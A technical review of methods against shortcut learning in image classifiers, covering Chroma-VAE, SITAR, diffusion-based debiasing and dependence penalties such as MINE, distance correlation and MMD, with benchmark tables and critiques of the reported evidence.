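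The Chroma-VAE paper recommends first choosing enough latent dimensions for the model to reconstruct images well, then giving z₁ just enough of them to hold the shortcut. It reports that a small fraction usually works, though z₁ gets half the dimensions in all the paper's larger tests.

Partial reconstructions can guide this choice without shortcut labels if the developer knows what the shortcut looks like. Otherwise, Yang and colleagues say, average accuracy is usually enough, because the results don't depend much on the settings. That advice is risky when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. On the coloured digits, choosing by average accuracy on such data would favour a z₂ that contains colour information, because it could reach nearly 90%, while a z₂ without it can't exceed 75%.

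A third setting is the weight β on the KL term. Because this term is the only thing that discourages a second copy, raising β above 1 could make z₂ cleaner. The β-VAE, an earlier design meant to make latent dimensions independent, uses the same weighting. Yang and colleagues tried it on the coloured digits.

| β | ID accuracy of the z₂ classifier | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
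| 1 (standard) | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Larger values made the classifier worse, and at 100 it did no better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that forcing latent dimensions to be independent can't separate colour from shape, because both correlate with the label and so with each other. In their training data, colour and shape indicate the same class in 70% of images.

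A simpler explanation, that the code was losing information about the digit, fits the numbers better. The KL term also penalises all information about the image, and *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes that raising the term's weight may remove information the code needs. If poor separation had let colour leak into z₂, ID accuracy would have risen towards 90% as OOD accuracy fell, but both fell together.

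At β = 0.5 the ID score is 1.7 points higher than the OOD score, the largest gap in the table. We would expect this if the lower penalty on a second copy let a little colour into z₂, but the gap is small and could be chance. Either way, raising β far enough to guarantee a z₂ free of colour would damage the features that the second classifier needs.

### Larger tests

Yang and colleagues then compared Chroma-VAE with ERM and JTT on four tasks. Two use CelebA. In one, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. In the other, it predicts whether annotators labelled a face attractive, and smiling is the shortcut. The third uses MF-Dominoes, images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or a dress. The clothing is the true label and the digit is the shortcut.

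The fourth task is to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About half of the 20,000 training images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and half from CheXpert. Yang and colleagues chose them so that 90% of the NIH images were negative and 90% of the CheXpert images positive. Like the pneumonia detector described at the start, a network can therefore predict the label by recognising where an X-ray came from.

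Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | ERM | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 64.2 / 29.4 | 65.3 / 28.3 | 82.0 / 54.4 |
| CelebA, attractive | 62.5 / 21.5 | 64.7 / 30.0 | 66.9 / 53.1 |
| MF-Dominoes | 50.4 / 0.61 | 50.6 / 0.81 | 78.5 / 73.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 85.0 / 10.3 | 64.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 57.8 |

Chroma-VAE has the best worst-group accuracy on all four. The result on MF-Dominoes is the most convincing, because ERM and JTT classified almost entirely by the digit, while Chroma-VAE correctly classified the clothing in about three quarters of the images in its worst group.

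Chroma-VAE's worst-group scores of 54.4% and 53.1% on CelebA are only slightly above the 50% that random guessing gives in every group of a two-class task, though its average of 82.0% on blond hair shows that it did much better than guessing in the other groups.

For the first three tasks, Yang and colleagues removed both minority groups from the training data, following the setup in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). For example, the training portraits included no blond men and no women without blond hair. The scores are therefore not comparable with the CelebA results of Li and colleagues or Sagawa and colleagues, whose training sets kept those groups.

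It also removes the examples that JTT relies on. Without a minority, the high-loss examples that JTT emphasises are just difficult majority examples, and the shortcut predicts their labels as well as any others. JTT therefore scores close to ERM on these tasks, apart from a moderate gain on the attractiveness task.

Chroma-VAE benefits when the shortcut always agrees with the label, because the shortcut then supplies the whole bit that the first classifier needs. The core feature adds nothing to the prediction, whereas shape added 0.07 bits on the coloured digits, so minimising the label loss is even less likely to encode the core feature in z₁. Yang and colleagues therefore expect their method to do better as the correlation gets stronger, while methods such as JTT do worse.

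But when the correlation is perfect, the training labels can't show which feature is intended. Lee and colleagues deal with this by training a network with several outputs that agree on the training data but make different predictions on unlabelled images from the test distribution. They then use a few labelled test images, 16 in most of their experiments, to choose an output. Chroma-VAE needs neither kind of test data and always discards whatever predicts the label most compactly. If a developer wanted to recognise the digits in MF-Dominoes instead of the clothing, the training images and labels would be the same, so Chroma-VAE would presumably still classify by clothing.

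The chest X-ray test kept its minority examples and is the most realistic of the four. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures, so the classifier had largely stopped relying on the source of the image without learning much about pneumonia. JTT also raised worst-group accuracy and lowered average accuracy, but its average was higher than Chroma-VAE's and its worst-group accuracy was lower.

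Yang and colleagues blame the VAE, which probably didn't model the X-rays well enough to capture every useful feature. The second classifier can use only the information in z₂, which is trained mainly through the reconstruction loss. That loss depends on how much a detail changes the image, not on its medical importance. A faint shadow on a lung may affect few pixels, so the VAE can leave it out and still reconstruct the X-ray well.

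## Where the latent split leaks, and an alternative that keeps the whole code

Without shortcut labels, Chroma-VAE relies on the shortcut being the feature that gives the most information about the label per bit of latent code. If it isn't, z₁ may encode the core feature instead, or only part of the shortcut.

### When the shortcut isn't the cheapest feature

Suppose a classifier has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. The core feature, redness, takes only a few bits to record. If most ripe tomatoes in the training photographs are on market stalls and most unripe ones are on the plant, the background is a shortcut that takes far more bits to describe. The label loss would put redness in z₁ and leave the background's details in z₂. The second classifier would then have to rely on the background, so Chroma-VAE would make shortcut learning worse. If the background had no link with ripeness,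 there would be no shortcut to remove, but the method would still discard redness and lose accuracy.

The shortcut also has to predict the label well. If colour agreed with the label on 65% of the coloured digits instead of 90%, it would carry 0.07 bits about the label. Shape carries 0.19 bits, so recording shape in z₁ would lower the label loss more than recording colour.

Waterbirds causes a different problem. The type of background, land or water, takes one bit and fits easily into z₁. But the decoder also has to reconstruct the bamboo or the waves, and those details reveal the type of background too. If they are in z₂, the second classifier can use them. Making z₁ large enough for the whole background would also make room in it for the bird. Yang and colleagues name the Waterbirds background as a shortcut that may contain too much information for their method, but they published no results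 on that dataset.

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) removed both minority groups from the training set, leaving 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, and tested Chroma-VAE on all four groups. Its worst-group accuracy was 11.21%, compared with 23.85% for ERM. They attribute the low accuracy to the background, which they say is complex and entangled with the rest of the image.

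The background can't fully explain the failure, because following it on every image would give 50% accuracy on the test set, and Chroma-VAE reached 70.46%. Always answering "landbird" would give 77.8%. The worst group, at 11.21%, must consist of waterbirds, because overall accuracy could not have exceeded 65.4% if it were either landbird group. The classifier probably favoured landbirds, as a nearest-neighbour method easily does when they make up three quarters of its training images. Part of the failure may therefore be that z₂ held too little information about the bird.

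On Camelyon17, Chroma-VAE scored 82.64% at the training hospitals and 74.45% at new ones, while ERM scored 95.59% and 81.63%. Chroma-VAE's score fell by 8.2 points and ERM's by 14.0, so the split may have reduced reliance on hospital-specific features. But Chroma-VAE still scored 7.2 points below ERM at the new hospitals, because the useful information it lost outweighed any gain in robustness.

### What the training data can't determine

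A method without shortcut labels must make some assumption of this kind. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related limit on disentanglement (separating the factors behind the images) in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018).

Take two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each with a standard normal distribution, such as the slant and thickness of a digit. Now define

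$$a = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Like s₁ and s₂, a and b are independent and standard normal, but each mixes slant with thickness. A decoder that first converts a and b back into s₁ and s₂ produces the same images with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the images which code is disentangled. Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution unchanged.

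The theorem means that a disentanglement method needs assumptions that suit the data. Disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real images and networks have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors.

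Chroma-VAE has class labels, which those methods lacked, but the labels don't identify the intended feature either. Shortcuts present a further difficulty because they are correlated with core features in training, while the theorem concerns independent factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found that the usual overall measures of disentanglement can miss problems in models trained on correlated factors, but that even weak supervision helped separate the factors.

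According to *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), a VAE's loss happens to favour directions like those that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. These directions don't necessarily separate a shortcut from a core feature. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) applied PCA to the features of pretrained networks and found that the main directions usually contained spurious features.

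### A shortcut that shrinks but stays

Even when z₁ captures the shortcut, a usable copy may remain in z₂. Pal and colleagues report that Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces the nearest-neighbour classifier. They attribute this to Chroma-VAE only reducing the scale of the shortcut in z₂.

A two-dimensional z₂, with one value for shape and one for colour, shows why scale matters. Shape and colour always agree in training, but the test image has the positive class's shape and the negative class's colour. In the last column, the colour values are 40 times smaller.

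| | Colour at full scale | Colour shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Test image (shape, colour) | (1, −2) | (1, −0.05) |
| Positive training image | (0.9, 2) | (0.9, 0.05) |
| Negative training image | (−1, −2) | (−1, −0.05) |
| Distance to the positive image | 4.0 | 0.14 |
| Distance to the negative image | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Nearest neighbour's answer | Negative | Positive |
| Linear score | 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 40 × (−0.05) = −1.5 |
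| Linear classifier's answer | Negative | Negative |

After the shrinking, colour hardly affects the distances, so the nearest neighbour is the image with the same shape. The linear classifier can still give the same answer as before just by multiplying its colour weight by 40.

The KL term hardly penalises such a small copy. A dimension with a mean of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.00125 natural-log units, or about 0.002 bits, compared with 1.8 bits for the full-size copy in the earlier example. The decoder can't make much use of the small copy, because the sampling noise is 20 times as large as the signal. But the second classifier trains on the means, which contain no sampling noise, so it can read the colour exactly. (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes Chroma-VAE as using a mutual-information criterion to keep the two subspaces different,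 but its loss has no separate term for this.)

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* calls a dimension passive if its mean stays close to 0, its standard deviation is close to 1 and the decoder does not use it. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that passive dimensions correlate with other dimensions, and so may still carry some information. Similarly, Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation made the dimensions of the sampled codes less correlated with each other, but generally made those of the means more correlated. None of these results comes from Chroma-VAE, but they make a leak through the means plausible.

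How much this leak matters is unclear, because the 2025 version of Pal and colleagues' paper gives no scores for the different classifiers. Shrinking a feature can also protect a linear classifier. Under plain gradient descent, a feature's effect on the score initially grows at a rate proportional to the square of the feature's scale, so making the colour 40 times smaller makes this growth 1,600 times slower. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights could then keep the classifier from using the colour. But Yang and colleagues train their second classifier with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and so cancels much of this slowdown. A nearest-neighbour classifier isn't fully protected either, because with enough training images in a few dimensions, even a colour difference of 0.1 could determine which neighbours are closest.

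Two simple experiments would help. One would rescale every dimension of z₂ to the same spread before running the nearest-neighbour classifier. If accuracy on the reversed colours then collapsed, that would show the method had depended on scale. The other would train and test the second classifier on sampled codes instead of means. With a standard deviation of 1, a sampled value from the small copy would have the right sign only 52% of the time, so it would be almost useless for predicting the colour.

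The latent split can also leak when the shortcut has labels. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found that in baseline models the subspace meant for the diagnosis still held a lot of information about the confounder, and that methods that explicitly penalise dependence between the subspaces generally separated them better.

### SITAR: adding noise where the label correlates

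Pal and colleagues' own method, SITAR, keeps the whole latent code and trains the classifier to be less sensitive to the dimensions that look like shortcuts. Each training step has four parts:

1. A β-VAE, with β set to 2, encodes a batch of images.
2. Each latent dimension j gets a score, the absolute correlation between its mean and the label, $v_j = |\mathrm{corr}(\mu_j, y)|$.
3. The method adds noise to the code in proportion to these scores: $\bar z_j = z_j + \alpha v_j e_j$, where $e_j$ is standard normal noise and α sets its overall strength.
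4. The classifier learns to predict the label from the noisy code, and to give similar outputs for the noisy and the original code.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \mathbb{E}_e\left[\ell(f(\bar z), y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_e\left[\lVert f(z) - f(\bar z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where f(z) is the classifier's list of class scores before it converts them to probabilities, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The VAE and the classifier train together. At test time, the classifier uses the means without added noise.

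The last term amounts to a penalty on the classifier's slope. Write $J_j$ for the rate at which the class scores change as dimension j changes. A small change δ in that dimension changes the scores by about $J_j\delta$. The noise in dimension j has variance $\alpha^2 v_j^2$ and is independent of the noise in the others, so

$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[\lVert f(z) - f(\bar z) \rVert^2\right] \approx \alpha^2 \sum_j v_j^2 \lVert J_j \rVert^2$$

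For the same slope, a dimension with a correlation of 0.72 receives about 52 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1. The cross-entropy on the noisy code adds a similar penalty, but that second penalty shrinks as the classifier becomes confident.

In principle, SITAR should handle shrunken copies well. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a colour value of ±0.05 can get as high a score as one of ±2. Using the smaller value requires a slope 40 times as steep, which multiplies the penalty by 1,600.

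On the coloured digits, SITAR reached 71.8% in distribution and 72.5% with the colours reversed, about the same as Chroma-VAE. To check the correlation score, Pal and colleagues trained a β-VAE on the digits without labels. One of its ten dimensions correlated with the label more strongly than the others, at about 0.72, and changing it altered the digit's colour while largely preserving its shape. They then changed one part of the method at a time.

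| Change to SITAR | Accuracy with colours reversed |
|---|---|
| None | About 70% |
| Small β | About 10% |
| Very little noise (α near 0) | About 10% |
| Equally strong noise in every dimension | Close to ERM |
| No consistency term (λ = 0) | Similar to ERM |

With a small β, the colour spreads across many dimensions and none of them stands out. Chroma-VAE is less sensitive to this and still scored 71.2% at β = 0.5, probably because it only needs the colour to be somewhere in z₁, while SITAR needs it to line up with individual dimensions.

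The result for λ = 0 contradicts one part of Pal and colleagues' explanation, namely that the noise makes shortcut dimensions uninformative. If the colour has a value of ±1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.72, the noise changes the colour's sign only 8% of the time. Ignoring the VAE's own sampling noise, the noisy colour therefore still matches the label on 83% of training images, while shape matches it on at most 75%. A classifier trained on the noisy codes alone still does better by following the colour, so the consistency term is needed to penalise that. The slope formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes small noise and these experiments used α = 1.

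### How strong the evidence for SITAR is

Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on 64 × 64-pixel versions of larger datasets, after removing the minority groups from the CelebA and Waterbirds training sets. The first three rows give average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The last row gives accuracy at the training hospitals, then at new ones. All figures are percentages.

| Task | ERM | Chroma-VAE | SITAR |
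|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 64.20 / 27.51 | 82.00 / 54.40 | 81.13 / 58.88 |
| CelebA, attractive | 54.42 / 15.29 | 66.90 / 53.10 | 63.62 / 60.95 |
| Waterbirds | 56.81 / 23.85 | 70.46 / 11.21 | 57.13 / 31.04 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.59 / 81.63 | 82.64 / 74.45 | 95.41 / 83.26 |

SITAR has the highest score in the second position on every task, but the comparison with Chroma-VAE on CelebA is weak. Pal and colleagues evidently copied Chroma-VAE's CelebA figures from Yang and colleagues. The figures are identical to the published ones, and the table gives them a standard deviation of exactly zero, although its caption describes averages over three seeds. The same method also scored differently in the two papers' setups. On the attractiveness task, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 21.5% in Yang and colleagues' experiment and 15.29% in Pal and colleagues'. SITAR's leads over Chroma-VAE, 4.5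 and 7.9 points, are similar in size to that difference. The worst group on the blond-hair task is probably blond men, and the test set contains only 180 of them, which alone gives each score a standard error of nearly four points.

Pal and colleagues call SITAR's advantage on Camelyon17 clear and significant. SITAR beat ERM by 1.6 points at the new hospitals, but its results had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across runs.

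On Waterbirds, SITAR's worst-group accuracy is 31.04%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier still depends heavily on the background or on the more common class. A weak slope penalty may be one explanation. The penalty's strength depends on λα², which was 10 for the coloured digits, 0.1 for CelebA and only 0.001 for Waterbirds. By the slope formula, if one class score changes by 3 for each unit of a dimension that correlates perfectly with the label, the penalty adds 90 to the loss at the digits' settings but only 0.009 at the Waterbirds settings.

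A background can also affect many dimensions. If 16 of them record it equally well, the classifier can use a sixteenth of the slope in each, which reduces the total penalty to a sixteenth. SITAR's 7-point lead over ERM on Waterbirds may therefore have little to do with the noise and more to do with the VAE. The same VAE classifier with no added noise would be a better baseline, but the 2025 version reports such ablations only on the coloured digits.

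SITAR also treats a high correlation with the label as a sign of a shortcut, which can be as wrong as treating the easiest feature to learn as one. In the tomato example, SITAR would add the most noise to redness. This should do less damage than Chroma-VAE, because the classifier can still use a penalised dimension when nothing else predicts the label well. But when the training set has no minority examples, the core feature agrees with the label as consistently as the shortcut does, so SITAR can distinguish them only if the VAE encodes the shortcut in one or a few dimensions and spreads the core feature over more.

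Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. If a dimension had high and low values for water and middling values for land, its correlation with the label could be zero, and a neural network could still use it without penalty. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns more generally that removing one shortcut can lead a model to use another that nobody has identified. Tests with a single known shortcut wouldn't detect this.

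In the 2025 version, Pal and colleagues chose the settings by class-balanced accuracy on validation images. For CelebA and Waterbirds, these images came only from the majority groups, so the measure can't favour a classifier that ignores the shortcut, as with Chroma-VAE.

The 2026 revision adds experiments that run SITAR on features from a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. For these experiments, Pal and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires shortcut labels. They took the competing methods' scores from the original papers, including scores for diffusion classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained from scratch except for a pretrained VAE. A higher score for SITAR could therefore come from the ResNet's pretraining.

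No other group seems to have published a test of SITAR. Pal and colleagues, who developed a competing method, appear to have published the only outside tests of Chroma-VAE, on Waterbirds and Camelyon17.

### Replacing the VAE with a diffusion model

Yang and colleagues suggested that a stronger generative model, such as a diffusion model, might improve their method on natural images. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model for a related purpose. An encoder turns each image into a set of concept tokens, and the diffusion model learns to rebuild the image guided by those tokens. This is meant to make each token describe a different attribute.

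To find the shortcut, they train a linear classifier on the tokens and select the images in each class that it classifies most confidently. They average each token's features over those images and compute

$$r_{c,k} = \left|\left\langle \bar E_{c,k},\; w_{1,k} - w_{0,k} \right\rangle\right|$$

Here $\bar E_{c,k}$ is the average for token k in class c, and $w_{1,k}$ and $w_{0,k}$ are the classifier's weights on that token for the two classes. A token with a high score strongly influences the classifier's choice between the classes. Zhao and colleagues treat the tokens with the highest scores in both classes as spurious.

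The method uses these tokens to estimate a shortcut label for each training image, rather than simply discarding them and classifying from the rest. It then trains two branches on top of a frozen pretrained image network, one to predict the class and the other the estimated shortcut label. Each branch's features pass through a projection that removes the directions associated with the other branch. Setting a direction to zero is safer than shrinking it, because later weights could scale a shrunken direction back up. Finally, the method applies Group DRO, using the estimated labels to define the groups.

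Zhao and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels on four benchmarks, while training at most 0.22% of the model's parameters. But their rule for choosing tokens would also select redness in the tomato example, because it picks whatever most influences a classifier trained on the biased data. Group DRO also needs some minority examples in the training data, and Pal and colleagues' Waterbirds and CelebA training sets contain none. Because the final classifier runs on a pretrained network, a high score alone wouldn't show that a diffusion model separates shortcuts better than a VAE. Showing that would take a comparison that changes only the source of the estimated shortcut labels.

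## Splitting the latent code when the shortcut is labelled

Chroma-VAE and SITAR both rely on an assumption about which feature is the shortcut, and under that assumption the shortcut in the tomato example is redness. The assumption is unnecessary if every training photograph is also labelled with its background. A model can then be trained to encode ripeness in one subspace and the background in another, with a penalty for any dependence between the two subspaces.

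### Finding the shortcut to label

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can label it. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, use a VAE to produce a list of suspects and leave the verdict to a person:

1. Train a β-VAE on the images, without labels.
2. Rank its latent dimensions by how differently their values are distributed in different classes, and by the weights a linear classifier gives them.
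3. Take a high-ranking dimension, vary its value while holding the others fixed, and decode the results. The pictures show what the dimension controls.

In a set of lemon photographs, one such dimension changed the zoom. Close-ups more often showed bad lemons, a shortcut that Müller and colleagues believe nobody had reported before. In chest X-rays for COVID-19, a dimension changed the patient's position. Across six datasets, including Waterbirds, the shortcut's dimension always ranked among the top three out of 10 or 32, so a person had only a few dimensions to inspect. With the tomatoes, a person who saw redness at the top of the list would leave that dimension unchanged.

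The rankings are more limited evidence than they appear, because Müller and colleagues tuned β for each dataset and researchers already knew about several of these shortcuts, which makes them easier to recognise. The dimensions also didn't always isolate a single feature. The one that changed the patient's position in the X-rays also changed the look of the lungs.

### One subspace for each label

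Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based image processing*, introduced a split of this kind to medical imaging. Write y for the diagnosis and s for the shortcut label. An encoder turns the image into a task subspace z_y and a shortcut subspace z_s, and a small classifier on each predicts its own label. In the common form, training minimises

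$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(\hat y(z_y),\, y) + \ell(\hat s(z_s),\, s)\right] + \lambda\, D(z_y, z_s)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, D measures dependence between the subspaces and λ sets the strength of the penalty. There is no decoder, so a faint shadow on a lung doesn't have to improve a reconstruction to enter the code. At test time the diagnosis comes from z_y alone, which means that new patients need no shortcut label.

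The classifier on z_s is needed because an encoder could satisfy the independence penalty by making z_s constant and keeping the shortcut in z_y. Something close to this happened in one version of the model in *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to several shortcuts. The task was to tell younger from older people in brain scans, and the shortcuts were sex and which of two health studies the scan came from. The shortcut subspace was barely predictive of either one (66.5% and 57.3% accuracy on balanced data). Accuracy on age fell from 94.2% with the training correlations to 33.2% with them reversed. A version that rescaled the losses during training fixed both problems.

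### Four penalties

Ordinary correlation is unsuitable for D because, like SITAR's score, it misses nonlinear relationships. Suppose the shortcut is the hospital, and one dimension of z_y is 0 for every scan from hospital A and either −1 or +1, equally often, for scans from hospital B. That dimension has zero correlation with the hospital, even though its value shows which hospital a scan came from.

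An adversary is a classifier that learns to predict the shortcut from the task code while the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder minimises the diagnosis loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. A gradient reversal layer trains both in one backward pass. It leaves the code unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. This removes only the shortcut information that the adversary can detect. In the hospital example, a logistic regression adversary gives the dimension a weight of zero and predicts 50% for every scan, so the encoder receives no gradient from it. A larger network could detect the pattern, but it has to keep adapting because the encoder changes at every step.

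Mutual information measures how much one code reveals about another, and it is zero only if they are independent. In the hospital example it is one bit. Nobody can compute it exactly for the codes of a deep network, so a method called MINE trains another network, T, to estimate it:

$$I(z_y; z_s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right]$$

Real pairs take z_y and z_s from the same image, and shuffled pairs take them from different images. If T can distinguish the two kinds of pair, the codes are dependent. But the right-hand side is only a lower bound on the mutual information, so a small value may just mean that T failed to detect the dependence. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, point out that lowering such a bound doesn't guarantee less mutual information. T also needs several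 updates for each encoder update, which makes MINE slow.

Distance correlation needs no extra network. For every pair of images in a batch, it measures the distance between their task codes and the distance between their shortcut codes. It then checks whether the two sets of distances vary together after subtracting the row and column averages of each distance matrix. If z_s is 0 for hospital A and 1 for hospital B, the distance correlation in the example is 0.67. With unlimited data, it is zero only when the codes are independent, but in training it is estimated from one batch. If the shortcut matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, a batch of 50 images contains on average 2.5 where they differ, and only those images distinguish the shortcut from the diagnosis.

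The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel measure, compares two sets of samples by their average similarity within and between the sets. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if both sets come from the same distribution. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) penalise the MMD between the codes of images with the shortcut and the codes of images without it. If the two distributions match, the code carries no information about the shortcut. A network can overfit this penalty by matching the distributions only on the training images, so Makar and colleagues check the MMD on held-out data and reject models that fail.

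The MMD formula in the 2026 benchmark *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* instead compares the distribution of z_y with that of z_s, which doesn't measure dependence. If z_s were an exact copy of z_y, their distributions would match and the penalty would be zero. The benchmark's poor scores for the MMD are therefore weak evidence against kernel measures in general.

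### What full independence costs

Even a perfect measure of dependence is a flawed penalty when the disease and the shortcut are correlated in the data. Suppose half the patients in a training set are men, and 95% of the men and 5% of the women are ill. A perfect diagnosis and a perfect record of the patient's sex then share 0.71 bits of information, and the penalty applies to all of it.

Removing it would make the diagnosis far less accurate. Independence requires the model to diagnose the same share of men and women as ill. If that share is 50%, at least 45% of the men are ill but get a negative result, and at least 45% of the women are healthy but get a positive one. Whatever the share, the model can be right on at most 55% of patients.

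Funke and colleagues prove that whenever two attributes are correlated, independent subspaces can't both keep all the information about their own attribute. They also work through an example in which x₁ and x₂ are noisy measurements of two quantities with a correlation of 0.8. The table shows how each training objective estimates the first quantity and how much of the variance its estimate explains.

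| Objective | Estimate of the first quantity | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction with full independence | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction with conditional independence | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model uses x₂ to compensate for noise in x₁, which stops helping when the correlation disappears. The second subtracts part of x₂ to make its two estimates uncorrelated, even though the true quantities are correlated, and it does worst in both settings.

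The third objective, Funke and colleagues' remedy, requires the task and shortcut codes to be independent only among examples with the same label. Among patients with the same diagnosis, for example, the task code should carry no information about the shortcut code, but the two codes may still be related across the whole dataset because the labels are. To enforce this, they shuffle the subspaces among images that share a label and train the encoder until a discriminator can't tell shuffled codes from real ones. On CelebA portraits in which most men smiled and most women didn't, the prediction-only model failed on 49% of the men who weren't smiling, and the conditional method failed on 25%. They avoided VAEs because the KL term pushes all latent dimensions towards independence, which conflicts with this goal.

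Penalties meant to enforce full independence can still work in practice, apparently because training doesn't fully satisfy them. In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) used MINE to train a model to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, with stroke thickness matching the class 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.5% on validation images with the same correlation, far above the roughly 55% that full independence allows. But on balanced test images, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted thickness from the task code with only 48.9% accuracy, which is chance level. The penalty had evidently removed the extra information about thickness and left what the digit itself implies about it.

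That outcome depends on the balance between the losses. When Fay and colleagues trained their brain-scan model without either of its two balancing mechanisms, its accuracy on age was between 46% and 54% on all three test sets, so removing the shortcut had also removed the age signal.

### How rebalancing changes the problem

The conflict disappears if the disease and the shortcut are independent in the training data. One can oversample the rare combinations or, as Makar and colleagues do, give each image the weight

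$$u(y, s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y, s)}$$

If the shortcut and disease labels match in 95% of images and each label is split evenly, a majority image gets a weight of 0.25/0.475, or 0.53, and a minority image gets a weight of 0.25/0.025, or 10. In the weighted data the shortcut no longer predicts the disease, so a code can be independent of the shortcut and still contain all the diagnostic information.

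These weights make averages noisier, about as variable as plain averages over a fifth as many images. Large networks can also memorise the few images with the largest weights, as Sagawa and Raghunathan's experiments with weighted groups showed. Makar and colleagues argue that the weights and the penalty are both needed, because the penalty alone biases the model and weighting alone gives estimates that vary too much. Neither helps if the training set contains no minority images, as in Yang and colleagues' CelebA tests.

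### The 2026 benchmark

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares these penalties, with and without oversampling, on three tasks:

- Morpho-MNIST, the same digit task with thin or thick strokes as the shortcut.
- CheXpert chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and sex as the shortcut.
- OCT scans of the retina, with drusen (deposits under the retina) as the diagnosis. The shortcut is an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies.

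In the main experiment, the shortcut matches the label in 95% of training images. The latent code has four dimensions, two for each subspace, except with the adversary, which works on a single shared code.

The first figure in each cell below is the AUROC for the main task, in per cent (guessing gives 50), on test images where the correlation is reversed. The second is a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at predicting the shortcut from the task code on balanced test images, where 50% is ideal. The last column instead gives training time in minutes for the three tasks in order.

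| Method | Morpho-MNIST | CheXpert | OCT | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88 / 80 | 46 / 85 | 74 / 84 | 1, 6, 5 |
| Rebalancing | 97 / 84 | 84 / 67 | 90 / 80 | 1, 2, 6 |
| Adversary | 96 / 59 | 64 / 69 | 93 / 76 | 10, 19, 11 |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 96 / 55 | 72 / 61 | 92 / 65 | 3, 8, 12 |
| Distance correlation | 92 / 64 | 49 / 76 | 88 / 77 | 6, 14, 11 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 98 / 52 | 85 / 54 | 98 / 55 | 3, 3, 10 |
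| MINE | 98 / 48 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 53 | 501, 52, 76 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 / 52 | 84 / 50 | 97 / 54 | 103, 23, 63 |
| MMD | 91 / 72 | 49 / 82 | 82 / 88 | 11, 5, 9 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 97 / 98 | 77 / 60 | 93 / 96 | 1, 1, 7 |

The paper concludes that the best models combine rebalancing with a split. Adding rebalancing to distance correlation improves results by 6, 36 and 10 points, but the combination beats rebalancing alone by only 1, 1 and 8 points. On CheXpert the standard deviations across the five training runs are 4 and 5 points, so the two methods are tied. The only larger gain is the 8 points on OCT, where the shortcut is artificial and rebalancing alone varied by 9 points between runs. Adding rebalancing to MINE improves only its speed.

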